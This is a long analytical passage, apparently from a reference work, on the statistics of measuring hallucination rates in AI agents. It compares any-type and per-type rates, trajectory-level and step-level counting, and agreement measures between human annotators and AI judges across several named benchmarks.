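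If the judges listed every type they found, the same sum would be too high. Gemini-3, the most accurate judge, put the rate for one agent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 57.5%. If it had also found a second type in 30% of the hallucinated outputs, the eight rates would add up to 74.8%, even though the number of hallucinated outputs would be the same. With three types on each of those outputs, the sum would reach 173%.

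Readers can see that a total above 100%, such as Trajel's 109.8%, can't be a hallucination rate. But Model_6's type rates add up to 66.7%, which looks plausible even though it is 14 percentage points above the correct rate. Subtracting the percentage of clean outputs from 100% gives the correct rate, however many labels each output has.

Jin and colleagues' expert-labelled benchmark allows up to three types per output, so adding the rates for each type would not give a valid overall rate. Someone who compared the summed rate from the experts' labels with the one from the judges' labels could conclude that the experts were stricter, when they had only listed more types per output.

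The judge labels each output with only the first hallucination it finds, so p(t) leaves out every output where type t occurred but the judge chose another type. If the judge makes no mistakes, the real rate of type t is therefore at least p(t) and could be as high as the overall rate. The eight type rates add up to the overall rate only because they omit overlaps, and that omission makes them less useful for deciding which fault to fix.

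Jin and colleagues also combine the results of three judges into what they call a calibrated distribution. They weight each judge by its credibility. The scores of 0.814, 0.688 and 0.600 become weights of about 39%, 33% and 29%, and the combined rate for each type is

calibrated rate of t = Σ w(j) × p(j, t),

where w(j) is the weight of judge j and p(j, t) is the share of outputs that the judge assigned to t. Because every judge's rates add up correctly, the combined ones do too. For the agent GUI-Owl-7B, the three judges reported overall rates of 54.5%, 39.0% and 41.8%. The eight calibrated rates should therefore add up to 45.8% (calculated for this reference).

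### The any-type rate as the headline figure

Most of the agent studies report an any-type rate first. This makes sense because that rate is closest to what a user wants to know, which is how often a run will contain something unreliable. The plant operator who asked about the chiller received a baseless report of an anomaly, and whether that error had one label or two made no practical difference to the operator.

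The any-type rate also depends on fewer decisions by the researchers. It stays the same regardless of how two labels relate or whether the number of labels is capped. Annotators who disagree about the type of a hallucination still count the same output as containing one.

Badave and colleagues make the main argument against reducing the labels to a yes or no, which is that it discards the information a developer needs to improve the system. A developer can't tell from a rate of 68% whether to add a check on tool results or to define the agents' roles more clearly.

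The rate can also fail to reflect real improvements. Suppose the labels in Trajel mark separate errors and developers eliminate all the scope errors. The number of labels would fall by 49, or 20%. But the 133 trajectories with a procedural or factual error would still count as hallucinated, so the any-type rate would fall from 68.4% to 59.1% at best. At most 21 of the 49 repaired trajectories would become clean, and repairing the other 28 or more would not change the rate.

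This gets worse as the rate approaches 100%. When nearly every output contains at least one hallucination, as in the legal benchmark, an agent can improve a lot before many of its outputs are free of hallucinations. The number of labels per output would show that progress sooner, but a study can raise that number by splitting one type into two that often overlap.

Neither measure accounts for harm. An invented anomaly and a harmless confusion about which agent should answer each add at least one label and make the trajectory count as hallucinated.

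On balance, the any-type rate is the better headline figure because it is easy to understand and is little affected by most of the ambiguities in the labels. It should be reported with the rate for each type and the number of labels per output. Medical researchers have a similar convention for side effects, since one patient may have several. *Adverse Events Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials of COVID-19 Vaccine*, a systematic review, checked trials against a standard for reporting harms and found that most reported both the number of adverse events and the number of patients who had them. Only six trials, or 10%, explained how they handled events that recurred in the same patient. Hallucination studies have a similar gap when they list a type once per output, however many times it occurs.

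Researchers could avoid most of these problems by publishing a table of how many outputs received each combination of labels. For Trajel, the table would have at most 32 rows, including one for clean trajectories, and readers could calculate all four measures from it. The legal benchmark's 27 types allow more than 134 million combinations, but its table would need rows only for the combinations that occurred, which cannot outnumber the outputs.

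## How the list of types and the unit counted move the rate

The any-type rate depends on the list of types, because an output with none of the listed errors counts as clean even if something else is wrong with it. It also depends on how much of an agent's work counts as one output and how serious an error must be to count. It stays the same if a study caps the number of labels per output or leaves unclear how the labels relate. The worked examples in this section were calculated for this reference.

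### Taking one type off the list

Scope errors are the most debatable of Trajel's five hallucination types. An agent makes a scope error when it acts outside its assigned role, and Badave and colleagues note that the content may be correct but come from the wrong agent. Someone who defines hallucinations as false or invented content might leave this type out.

Dropping scope errors from the list of types would change the figures just as eliminating every scope error would. This would remove 49 labels but at most 21 hallucinated trajectories, so the share of trajectories with any type of hallucination could fall from 68.4% to as low as 59.1%, even though the agents' behavior had not changed.

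Excluding scope errors could have a larger effect on a single agent. Model_6, which has the lowest any-type rate, has only two scope labels, so its rate would stay between 47.6% and 52.4%. Model_19 has 18 scope labels on its 27 hallucinated trajectories. Sixteen of the 27 also have a procedural label and would still count as hallucinated, but the other 11 might not, so the rate could fall from 64.3% to as low as 38.1%. Excluding scope errors could therefore change which configuration ranks first.

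Two lists can also classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose a legal agent knows the number of the article it needs but searches for it by description instead of looking it up directly. Zhou and colleagues count this as a tool-call error, because their rules give priority to direct lookup when the agent knows the number. Under the Trajel prompt, it would probably count as a suboptimal choice of tool, not a hallucination.

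Zhou and colleagues also count any tool call too malformed for the software to read. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a much shorter list, with one type each for planning, tool use and misreading a tool's results. They focus on errors subtle enough to pass a format check, since agent frameworks often catch the obvious ones.

### Why longer lists give higher rates

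If the labels for existing types don't change, adding a type to the list can only raise the any-type rate or leave it the same, because outputs already counted as hallucinated stay counted. With perfect labelling, the rate depends on which errors the list covers, not on how many types it divides them into. Splitting tool errors into wrong tools and wrong arguments, for example, would add labels but no hallucinated outputs.

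Real judges make mistakes, so the number of entries matters too. Suppose a judge wrongly reports each type in 2% of clean outputs, and these false alarms are independent of each other. With k types on the list, the share of clean outputs that get at least one label is

1 − 0.98ᵏ.

The chance that the judge wrongly flags a clean output is about 10% with a list of five types and 42% with a list of 27. If half of an agent's outputs are clean and the judge misses no real errors, the reported hallucination rate would be 55% with the short list and 71% with the long one.

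For the legal benchmark, 42% is probably too high even if the 2% is right, because not every type applies to every question. Each question has a checklist of the legal-content types the judge should consider. Zhou and colleagues print the checklist for a question about a salesman who signed a contract without authority, and it includes 12 of the 19 types. With the eight procedural types, the judge has at most 20 chances to raise a false alarm on that question, which lowers the 42% to 33%.

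False alarms may also cluster, since the judge uses one prompt for each of the seven groups of types. If the types in a group always gave false alarms together, there would be only seven independent chances of a false alarm, and the figure would be 13%.

However, 2% may be too low. Trajel's judge flagged 36 of the 71 trajectories that human annotators considered clean, and it had only five types to choose from.

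### Frequency and density in the legal benchmark

Zhou and colleagues report two main measures. Hallucination frequency is the any-type rate over all 27 types. They add a second measure, density, because frequency treats a run with one type of error the same as a run with ten. They calculate density separately for the legal-content layer and the procedural layer:

density = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (types found in run r ÷ types that apply to run r),

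where N is the number of runs. (A note under their formula describes the divisor as the number of categories in the layer, but the text says that it includes only the applicable ones.)

Across the 18 systems, frequency ranges from 0.890 to 0.987, while procedural density ranges from 0.172 to 0.470. The highest frequency is only 11% above the lowest, but the highest density is 2.7 times the lowest. Frequency varies little because nearly every run contains at least one type on the list.

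The table lists five of the systems. ReAct is a general agent framework that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and LawThinker is a legal framework that gathers material and then verifies it. The "both layers" column follows from inclusion–exclusion.

| System | All 27 types | Legal-content types only | Procedural types only | Both layers in one run | Procedural density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
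| Gemini-3.1-Pro, ReAct | 0.890 | 0.879 | 0.617 | 0.606 | 0.247 |
| GPT-5.4, LawThinker | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.462 | 0.453 | 0.172 |
| GPT-5.4, ReAct | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.601 | 0.595 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, ReAct | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.251 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LawThinker | 0.987 | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.888 | 0.470 |

GPT-5.4 has the same overall frequency in both frameworks, but errors from both layers appear in 59.5% of its ReAct runs and 45.3% of its LawThinker runs (0.900 + 0.462 − 0.909). The extra procedural errors in ReAct almost all occur in runs that already have a legal error, so they do not affect the overall frequency.

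By the same figures, removing the eight procedural types would lower GPT-5.4's rate by less than one percentage point in either framework, and no system's rate by more than 6.5 points. Removing the 19 legal-content types instead would lower GPT-5.4's rate from 91% to 46% in LawThinker and to 60% in ReAct. The best system also changes with the list. It is Gemini-3.1-Pro in ReAct on all 27 types, Qwen3.6-27B in ReAct on the legal-content types alone, and GPT-5.4 in LawThinker on the procedural types alone.

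Part of the gap between frameworks may come from how much reasoning the judge can see. Zhou and colleagues suppressed the models' built-in reasoning text in LawThinker, so the judge read only the explicit dialogue. A ReAct agent writes out a thought at every step, which gives the judge more to find fault with. Visible reasoning can't explain the whole gap, though, because Qwen3.5-9B made procedural errors in more of its runs in LawThinker (0.931) than in ReAct (0.823).

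### Errors that occur together

Each extra type adds less to the share of runs with any error when errors cluster in the same runs, and the procedural errors in the legal benchmark seem to cluster strongly. In LawThinker, 46% of GPT-5.4's runs had a procedural error, and the density was 0.172. If all eight procedural types applied to every run and occurred independently, that density would mean that at least 78% of the runs had one.

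Zhou and colleagues study this clustering with a measure called lift, which compares how often two types occur together with how often they would by chance:

lift(s, t) = P(s and t) ÷ (P(s) × P(t)).

A lift of 1 means two types are independent. The lift is 2.82 between wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal, and 2.59 between mistakes about the steps of a court case and mistakes about its procedural outcome. The highest lift between groups is 7.07, between confusing the rank of legal sources and mixing up doctrinal positions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such errors share mechanisms, and they suggest using common types as early warnings of rarer ones.

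A high lift could also arise because some types apply to only some questions, and the judge must mark a type as absent wherever it does not apply. If two types apply to the same seventh of the questions and occur independently within that seventh, their lift over the whole benchmark would be 7, even with no shared mechanism.

The only types that do not apply in the checklist for the salesman's contract are the five about court procedure and the two with the lift of 7.07. One checklist is weak evidence, but it suggests the two types may tend to apply to the same questions. Calculating lift only over questions where both types apply would show how much of the association remains.

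Lift is also a poor guide to the overall rate. It can't exceed one divided by the rate of the more common type, so if a pair has a lift of 7.07, each type occurs in at most about 14% of runs.

### Steps and trajectories

Trajel and the legal benchmark both count whole runs. By Badave and colleagues' rule, a trajectory is hallucinated if any of its steps contains any type of hallucination. If each step has a probability p of containing one, and the steps are independent, the rate for trajectories of n steps is

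1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent hallucinates in 5% of its steps, and the steps are independent, it will hallucinate at least once in about 40% of ten-step runs. Both figures describe the same agent, so a reader who compared one study's 5% with another's 40% would be badly misled.

Steps are rarely independent, because an early error often causes later ones. In 100 trajectories of ten steps each, a 5% hallucination rate per step means 50 steps with hallucinations. They could all fall in five trajectories or be spread over 50, so the share of trajectories with at least one hallucination could be anything from 5% to 50%.

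An agent can also lower its trajectory rate by taking fewer steps. At 5% per step, a five-step run has a 23% chance of containing a hallucination. A lower trajectory rate benefits the user, but it does not mean that the agent is more reliable at each step. Filtering out short runs can also change the rate. Liu and colleagues exclude runs with only one or two valid steps because these resemble ordinary chatbot responses. The same filter would probably raise the rate in a study that flagged a run for any bad step.

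A large improvement in the rate per step can nearly disappear when the unit counted is the whole trajectory. Jin and colleagues label single steps, and according to their most accurate judge, their training reduced the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 57.5% to 25.0%. If those rates applied independently to every step of a ten-step task, the share of trajectories with at least one hallucination would fall only from almost 100% to 94%. Their queries are unusually error-prone, so the rates on ordinary tasks are probably lower, but the improvement would shrink in the same way on any long task with a high rate per step.

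Output length can vary between tasks even within one study. In the legal benchmark, the frequency of legal-content errors is close to 1.00 for two long-form tasks, adjudication analysis and case analysis, but 0.82 for questions of legal knowledge and 0.81 for predicting judgments. Zhou and colleagues suggest that shorter answers leave less room for error. The two long-form tasks have similar frequencies but differ in density, which is 0.492 for adjudication analysis and 0.293 for case analysis.

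The frequency also varies by area of law, at 0.95 for criminal procedure and 0.65 for jurisprudence, the theory of law. Zhou and colleagues say this is because theoretical questions offer fewer chances to misstate a provision, a deadline or a fact. Fewer of the 27 types probably also apply to such questions.

Hallucination counts by task position also depend on how many trajectories reach each task. Trajel's annotators located 36 hallucinations in the first task of a trajectory, 63 in the third and 9 in the eighth. Badave and colleagues suggest that the risk grows as context accumulates and then shrinks as the remaining work narrows, but the published figures do not show how many trajectories reached an eighth task. If all 225 reached the third task but only 20 reached the eighth, the rates could be as high as 28% for the third and 45% for the eighth.

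### Final answers and whole trajectories

Some evaluations check only the final answer, which takes less work but misses errors in earlier steps. The chiller agent's final answer reads like an ordinary finding and gives no sign that the detector returned an empty result. Across Trajel, annotators classified 179 locations where hallucinations arose by part of the step, and only 58 were in responses. Most of the others were in actions and thoughts. Some of those errors would have carried through to the answer, but someone reading only the answer could not have traced them to their source.

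Zhou and colleagues measure this gap with a "right-answer-wrong-reason" rate, the share of runs with a correct final answer that still contain at least one error from a given layer. For legal content, the rate averages 68%, with a fairly narrow range of 61% to 78%.

The procedural rate averages 37% but ranges from 7% to 85%. GPT-5.4 had rates of 8% in ReAct and 11% in LawThinker, and a family of small agents trained for legal search stayed at 10% or below. Qwen3.5-9B in LawThinker had the highest rate, 85%. Checking only final answers would therefore understate some agents' hallucination rates much more than others'.

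The 68% probably overstates the problem on ordinary legal questions. It covers only closed-ended questions, and the filtering had already removed the easier ones, so a correct answer is more likely to be a lucky guess. False alarms could also account for part of the 68%. If all 19 legal-content types applied, a 2% false-alarm rate for each would flag 32% of runs with no legal error.

Whole trajectories are also harder to judge. Qiu and colleagues planted errors in real agent trajectories and asked 14 models whether each trajectory contained a hallucination and, if so, where it began. The best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Their scoring gives half credit for "uncertain", so a model that always gave that answer would score 50%. On factual errors in ordinary text, the best model reached about 84%. Judging trajectories instead of final answers will catch more kinds of error,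 but it is likely to produce more wrong verdicts.

### How serious an error has to be

Researchers also have to decide whether to count small slips. Jin and colleagues exclude slips that the agent corrects itself or that are too mild to affect its decision, labeling them "No Fatal Hallucination". For example, they do not count it as a hallucination when the agent clicks on different coordinates from those in its reasoning but still hits the right button.

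The same category covers valid actions that differ from the reference answer. An agent might choose a search suggestion instead of typing the full query, or click the icon beside a label instead of the label. An automatic comparison with the reference would mark these as errors.

The tolerance δ sets this threshold in Jin and colleagues' formal definition, but they give it no numerical value, so annotators decide case by case. The prompt for the AI judges includes an instruction to report a type if they detect "any" hallucination, but it also includes the option for harmless ones, so two judges could notice the same slip and reasonably give different answers.

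The other studies set the threshold in different places:

- Liu and colleagues count a run only if the final answer is wrong, so an error that the agent corrects in time never counts.
- Badave and colleagues tell reviewers not to treat self-correction as a hallucination, although their formal rule flags a trajectory for any bad step and makes no exception for later corrections.
- Zhou and colleagues apply a threshold to some types only. Omitting a legal exception counts only if the exception decides the answer, but citing the right article and the wrong paragraph counts even if nothing depends on it.

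Thresholds have a large effect on long runs, where small errors accumulate. In the example with ten steps and a 5% rate per step, if half of the errors are harmless or corrected, excluding them lowers the trajectory rate from 40% to 22%.

There is a good case for excluding corrected slips, because they do not reach the user and counting them would penalize agents that check their work openly. Deciding whether to exclude harmless slips is harder, because the harm can depend on circumstances unrelated to the agent. A click slightly off target will hit a large button but miss a small one. Under Jin and colleagues' threshold, an agent with poor aim could therefore have a low hallucination rate in an app with large buttons and a high rate in one with small buttons.

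## Agreement between annotators and judges

Two people who apply the same definitions to the same run can label it differently, and an AI judge may disagree with both. If a study uses only one annotator or judge, readers can't tell how much its hallucination rate depends on which one it used. Agreement measures can show this, but they are harder to use when outputs have several labels, because two sets of labels can partly match.

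### Comparing two label sets

Suppose a person and a judge label the same four outputs, using three of Trajel's types.

| Output | Person | Judge | Exact match | Jaccard similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Procedural | Procedural | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Procedural, factual | Procedural | No | 1/2 |
| 3 | Factual | Scope | No | 0 |
| 4 | Clean | Clean | Yes | 1 |

The simplest measure is exact match, the share of outputs to which the person and the judge assigned identical sets of labels. Here it is 50%. Exact match gives output 2, where the judge found one of the person's two types, the same score as output 3, where the judge found neither.

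Jaccard similarity gives partial credit. For two sets A and B, it is the number of types they share divided by the number of types that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|.

For two clean outputs, the value would be zero divided by zero, so researchers usually set it to 1. The average over the four outputs is 0.625.

Neither measure allows for luck. Cohen's kappa does, by comparing the observed agreement, p, with the agreement expected by chance, e:

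κ = (p − e) ÷ (1 − e).

When each output can have several labels, researchers can calculate a separate kappa for each type, treating it as a yes-or-no question. For example, a person and a judge might label four outputs and agree on all four about procedural errors, giving a kappa of 1. They might agree on three of the four about scope errors and still get a kappa of 0. This happens if the person never uses the scope label and the judge uses it once, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 75%.

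A separate kappa for each type does not show that the judge chose scope in place of factual on output 3. Krippendorff's alpha can compare whole sets:

α = 1 − (observed distance ÷ expected distance).

The observed distance is the average distance between the two label sets on the same output. The expected distance is the average over all pairs of label sets in the data, whichever outputs they came from. Researchers choose how to measure the distance.

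One option comes from Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*. The MASI distance is

distance = 1 − J × m,

where m is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a type the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. An annotator who leaves out a label therefore disagrees less than one who substitutes another. On output 2 the distance is 1 − 1/2 × 2/3, or 2/3. If one annotator labelled the chiller run procedural and factual, and another labelled it procedural and referential, the distance would be 8/9.

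For the four outputs, the average observed distance is 0.42 and the expected distance is 0.81, so alpha is 0.49. Alpha would be 0.52 with Jaccard distance (1 − J) and 0.42 with exact matching. Alphas from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies use the same distance.

All of these measures ignore whether an annotator's labels are joined by "and" or "or". If one annotator chooses attribute and another chooses attribute and relation, the MASI distance is 2/3 either way. But "and" means the first annotator missed an error, while "or" means both found the same error and the second was less sure of its cause.

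Allowing several labels also makes accidental agreement more likely. *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-label Annotations* (Marchal, Scholman and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem for linguistic data, where a sentence can have more than one valid interpretation. One measure it tests counts two annotators as agreeing if their sets share any label. With five equally common types, two annotators who each pick one at random will agree 20% of the time. If each picks two at random, their sets will share at least one type 70% of the time (calculated for this reference).

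An observed agreement of 85% would therefore be impressive with single labels but much less so with double labels. Corrected for chance as in kappa, it becomes 0.81 with single labels and 0.50 with double labels. Marchal and colleagues propose estimating the chance level by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing random samples from the data. They show that the share of double labels affects the agreement measures, and that this adjustment for chance can make datasets easier to compare.

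### Agreement on presence and on type

Annotators and judges agree more often on whether an output contains a hallucination than on the type of hallucination. The percentages in the table are not corrected for chance agreement.

| Comparison | Whether there is a hallucination | Which type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentHallu, between annotators | 98.9% | 81.9% |
| Trajel, judge and human | 78.6% | 58.2% (identical sets, where both found a hallucination) |
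| HalluClear, Gemini-3 and experts | 89.8% | 81.4% |
| HalluClear, Seed-1.8 and experts | 78.7% | 68.8% |
| HalluClear, Qwen3-VL and experts | 76.0% | 60.0% |

This pattern is partly arithmetic. Two labellers who give an output the same types also agree on whether it contains a hallucination, so exact agreement on type cannot exceed agreement on presence for the same outputs. The size of the gap between the two is therefore more informative than its direction.

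In AgentHallu, deciding whether a hallucination was present was unusually easy. Liu and colleagues had annotators compare the agent's final answer with a known correct one, so the 98.9% agreement mostly measures how reliably people can tell whether two answers match. Annotators had to use judgment to choose among the five categories and to find the step responsible for the hallucination. Agreement on the step was 77.9% overall and only 69.2% for general-assistant questions.

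These figures are from the annotators' first attempts, before they settled their disagreements by discussion. The figures may still overstate agreement somewhat, because AI models had suggested a step responsible for the hallucination for the annotators to check, and two people who start from the same suggestion are more likely to agree.

In AgentHallu, the gap between agreement on whether a hallucination is present and agreement on its category remains after correcting for chance. If annotators used each category about as often as it appears in the final dataset, chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.98 for presence and 0.77 for category (calculated for this reference).

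In Trajel, the judge and the human annotators agreed on whether a hallucination was present for 176 of 224 trajectories. Both found a hallucination in 141 of these, and they chose identical types for 82. The mean Jaccard similarity over the 141 was 0.746, so the 59 mismatched pairs averaged about 0.39, and many of them matched partially. Including the 35 trajectories that both considered clean, the judge and the humans gave the same complete verdict on 117 of 224, or 52%.

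Badave and colleagues also report 32 trajectories where the reviewer and the judge both found a hallucination but disagreed about its type or location, which is hard to reconcile with the 59. The 32 may come from a separate field in which reviewers recorded whether they agreed, partly agreed or disagreed with the judge. A reviewer could have accepted an assessment that differed slightly from their own.

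HalluScope, the dataset of image descriptions with labelled spans, provides less direct evidence. Three annotators each checked the existing labels on 100 samples and decided whether the span boundaries and types were correct. Their pairwise agreement was 76%, 74% and 66%. Jin, Huang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the types, but the percentages combine agreement on types with agreement on boundaries.

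The paper takes a majority vote, which approved 86% of the samples, as confirmation that the labels are of high quality, but the individual figures are less encouraging. Each annotator approved between 76% and 80% of the samples, so they would often agree by chance. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are about 0.25, 0.24 and 0.01, and the three annotators unanimously approved only 54 of the 100 samples (calculated for this reference). The test was strict, since the test samples average 4.6 hallucinated spans and one wrong label could make a whole sample incorrect.

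### Kappa for each type in Trajel

Badave and colleagues publish the counts behind each kappa. The raw agreement column was calculated for this reference. The last row covers 224 trajectories instead of 225.

| Type | Both | Judge only | Human only | Neither | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | 33 | 9 | 16 | 167 | 88.9% | 0.656 |
| Procedural | 78 | 26 | 17 | 104 | 80.9% | 0.613 |
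| Factual | 50 | 24 | 15 | 136 | 82.7% | 0.595 |
| Logical | 4 | 6 | 17 | 198 | 89.8% | 0.211 |
| Referential | 3 | 7 | 14 | 201 | 90.7% | 0.176 |
| Any type | 141 | 36 | 12 | 35 | 78.6% | 0.456 |

Referential hallucinations have the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa. The judge and the humans both rarely used the label, so they agreed on the many trajectories where neither applied it, but the judge labeled only three of the humans' 17 cases. With so few cases, the kappa is imprecise, and a rough 95% interval calculated for this reference runs from below zero to about 0.5.

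The claim by Badave and colleagues that detecting a hallucination is easier than classifying it holds for the two rare types and for exact sets, but not for the three common types taken one at a time. After the correction for chance, the judge agreed with the humans better on scope, procedural and factual errors than on whether there was any hallucination at all (the last row). Hallucinations are so common in Trajel that the judge and the humans would agree on presence in 61% of trajectories by chance. A false alarm of any type on a clean trajectory also counts against the judge in the last row.

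Badave and colleagues attribute the differences in agreement between types to the evidence each type requires. They say that scope, procedural and factual errors need only local evidence, while logical and referential errors need reasoning across steps. This conflicts with their account of the taxonomy, in which scope errors require the most context. If context were the main difficulty, scope errors should have had the lowest kappa.

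A difference in definitions could explain the result for referential errors. The judge's prompt defines them more narrowly than the formal definition does, so a human who followed the formal definition would find cases that the prompt excludes. More reasoning ability would not help the judge find those cases.

The low kappas also do not show that the types are ambiguous to people, although Badave and colleagues conclude this. The kappas compare people with a judge, and the study does not report agreement between two people on the same trajectories. Models can do badly on a task that people find fairly clear. In AgentHallu, human agreement on the responsible step was highest for tool-use questions, at 85.4%, yet five leading commercial models located tool-use hallucinations correctly only 11.6% of the time on average.

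The human labels may also not be independent of the judge's. Badave and colleagues describe the reviewers as blind to the judge's output, but their protocol says that each reviewer received a file containing the judge's assessment, with instructions to ignore it at first. Any reviewer who looked at it early could have been influenced, which would inflate the measured agreement.

### HalluClear's credibility score

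Jin and colleagues give each judge a credibility score, which counts an answer as right if it matches any label in the experts' set. This rule suits "or" labels, because if the experts cannot tell whether an agent misread a button or misjudged its position, it would be unfair to mark a judge wrong for choosing either. It also suits shared errors, where every listed type is correct.

The rule is too generous under "and", because a judge gets full credit for finding just one of three separate errors in an output. The prompt asks for only one answer, so the judge can't do better, but its score doesn't measure whether it noticed the other two errors.

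Larger sets also make guessing easier, but this has little effect on the score of the best judge, Gemini-3. Even if every set had two types, so that a random guess had a 2/9 chance of being right, correcting Gemini-3's score of 81.4% for chance would still give 0.76.

Consistent confusion between types could have a larger effect. A judge that called every bad click a relation error would be unable to tell the types apart, but it would still be scored as correct on both "Layers" cases and the brightness-slider case, because relation is an accepted type in all three. The type rates computed from its labels would overstate relation errors.

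A fairer score would depend on how the listed types are related. For "or" and shared errors, the judge would earn full credit for naming any listed type. For "and", the judge would list every type it found, and its credit would be the share of the separate errors it identified, minus a deduction for false alarms.

Jin and colleagues also report how accurately judges decide whether an output is hallucinated at all, a simpler task that is more relevant to the overall rate. The published accuracy, precision and recall for most judges imply that about 67% of the benchmark items contain hallucinations (calculated for this reference), so a judge that flagged everything would be about 67% accurate. Qwen3-VL's accuracy of 76.0% is about 9 percentage points above that baseline, and Gemini-3's 89.8% is about 23 points above it. The corresponding kappas would be about 0.46 and 0.76.

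### Adding judges' answers to the experts' labels

The experts' labels are also not fully independent of the judges. When several judges failed on the same item, the annotators could add the judges' answer to the correct set. Jin and colleagues defend this as a conservative way to improve the labels, since the annotators had to agree unanimously on every addition.

The defence is partly persuasive. A protocol with overlapping types will leave out some valid labels, and a judge's explanation can reveal one that nobody considered. Marking a defensible answer as wrong would make the benchmark worse.

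The check mainly corrects label errors that lowered the judge's score. Suppose a judge matches the expert labels on 60 of 100 items, and the annotators reopen the 40 mismatches and accept the judge's answer on 10 of them. Its score rises to 70% although the judge has not changed. The judge may also have matched mistaken expert labels on some of the other 60, but the annotators would have no reason to reopen those.

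Jin and colleagues also revised the judges' prompt over several rounds on the same benchmark. The final scores are therefore based on items that helped shape both the prompt and the reference labels. A separate set of items, labelled once and not used for any revisions, would better show how the judges perform on new outputs.

The researchers take the final ranking as evidence that the benchmark is reliable, because newer models generally score higher than older ones. This evidence is weak, since stronger models would probably score higher even if the benchmark had many labelling errors.

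The results are more concerning when the items are divided by annotator. The researchers expected each judge to be about equally accurate on each annotator's items. However, the six judges other than Gemini-3 were 78% to 84% accurate about presence on annotator A's items and only 57% to 63% accurate on annotator C's, while Gemini-3 stayed at about 90%. Annotator C may have had harder items or applied the protocol differently. Having the annotators relabel a sample of one another's items would help separate these explanations.

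### How disagreement changes Trajel's rates

The hallucination rate for Trajel is 79.1% by the judge's labels and 68.3% by the humans'. The gap comes from the 36 trajectories that only the judge flagged and the 12 that only the humans flagged, a net difference of 24. Disagreement about types doesn't directly contribute to it.

The judge flagged more trajectories than the human annotators but assigned slightly fewer type labels in total, so it assigned fewer labels per flagged trajectory on average (calculated for this reference from the published counts).

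| Who found a hallucination | Trajectories | Judge's labels | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 141 | 192 | 231 |
| Judge only | 36 | 47 | 0 |
| Human only | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Neither | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 224 | 239 | 246 |

On the 141 trajectories that both the judge and the human annotators flagged, the judge assigned 39 fewer labels than the annotators, omitting most of their logical and referential labels. Disagreement about whether a trajectory contained any hallucination added 32 labels to the judge's total, which nearly cancelled the difference. Two totals can therefore be similar despite large disagreements in opposite directions.

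The judge probably flagged extra trajectories because its rules for what counts as a hallucination differed from the human reviewers' rules. The reviewers were supposed to count an agent's failure as a hallucination only when there was clear evidence that it had fabricated information. The judge's prompt lists stopping early as a procedural hallucination, and 20 of the 47 labels on the trajectories that only the judge flagged are procedural. Badave and colleagues also found that the judge often misclassified simple repetition as hallucination and sometimes labelled an agent's honest report of a tool failure as a factual error.

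Overlap can still affect the hallucination rate indirectly when only one type might apply and its boundary is unclear. For example, an agent that stops early after a tool failure may have skipped a required step, or it may have sensibly recognized a limitation. If it did nothing else wrong, the decision about that one type determines whether the whole trajectory counts as containing a hallucination.

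The configurations also rank differently under the judge than under human annotators. The judge's rates below were calculated for this reference from the precision and recall published for each configuration.

| Configuration | Human rate | Judge's rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model_6 | 52.4% | 64.3% |
| Model_19 | 64.3% | 88.1% |
| Model_7 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Model_12 | 71.4% | 76.2% |
| Model_16 | 80.0% | 100% |
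| Model_17 | 81.0% | 83.3% |

The humans gave Model_19 the second-lowest hallucination rate, but the judge gave it the second-highest. The judge flagged 11 of the 15 Model_19 trajectories that the humans had marked clean. Badave and colleagues suggest that Model_19's many scope errors made the judge less accurate, but the humans had found no scope errors in those 11 trajectories. Something else about Model_19's runs, such as repetition, may have triggered the false alarms.

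Treating the annotators as correct is reasonable for a first comparison, but they could also have missed errors. Trajel's hallucination rate is 62.9% if a hallucination counts only when both the annotators and the judge found it, and 84.4% if either verdict is enough. A third reviewer could narrow this range by examining the 48 disputed trajectories, which would take six to ten hours at the reviewers' usual pace.

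### Three judges and the same agents

Jin and colleagues had three judges measure the same agents before and after training. Each cell gives the two hallucination rates.

| Agent | Gemini-3 | Seed-1.8 | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% → 25.0% | 56.6% → 24.5% | 56.7% → 26.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% → 21.3% | 39.0% → 23.0% | 41.8% → 22.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% → 21.7% | 38.5% → 21.6% | 40.2% → 23.0% |

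According to all three judges, training greatly reduced every agent's hallucination rate, but the size of the reduction for GUI-Owl depended on the judge. Its rate fell by 33 percentage points according to Gemini-3 and by 16 according to Seed-1.8.

Gemini-3 flagged hallucinations in 54.5% of GUI-Owl's outputs and Seed-1.8 in 39.0%, so Gemini-3 must have flagged at least 15% of the outputs where Seed-1.8 flagged nothing. Confusion between the eight types cannot explain this gap, because it does not affect the overall rate.

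The boundary between a type and "No Fatal Hallucination" could account for some of these cases. For example, tapping a search suggestion is usually a valid alternative to typing the query, but it can count as an instruction error if the agent was told to type. A judge that applies instructions strictly would report a higher hallucination rate than one that checks only the result.

The way GUI-Owl presents its reasoning may also contribute to the gap. The judges differed by 15 points before training and by less than two afterwards, when all the agents had learned to write out their observations and plans in a fixed structure. Clearer reasoning might have left the judges less to interpret. The published rates are not enough to test this, because training also removed many of the errors.

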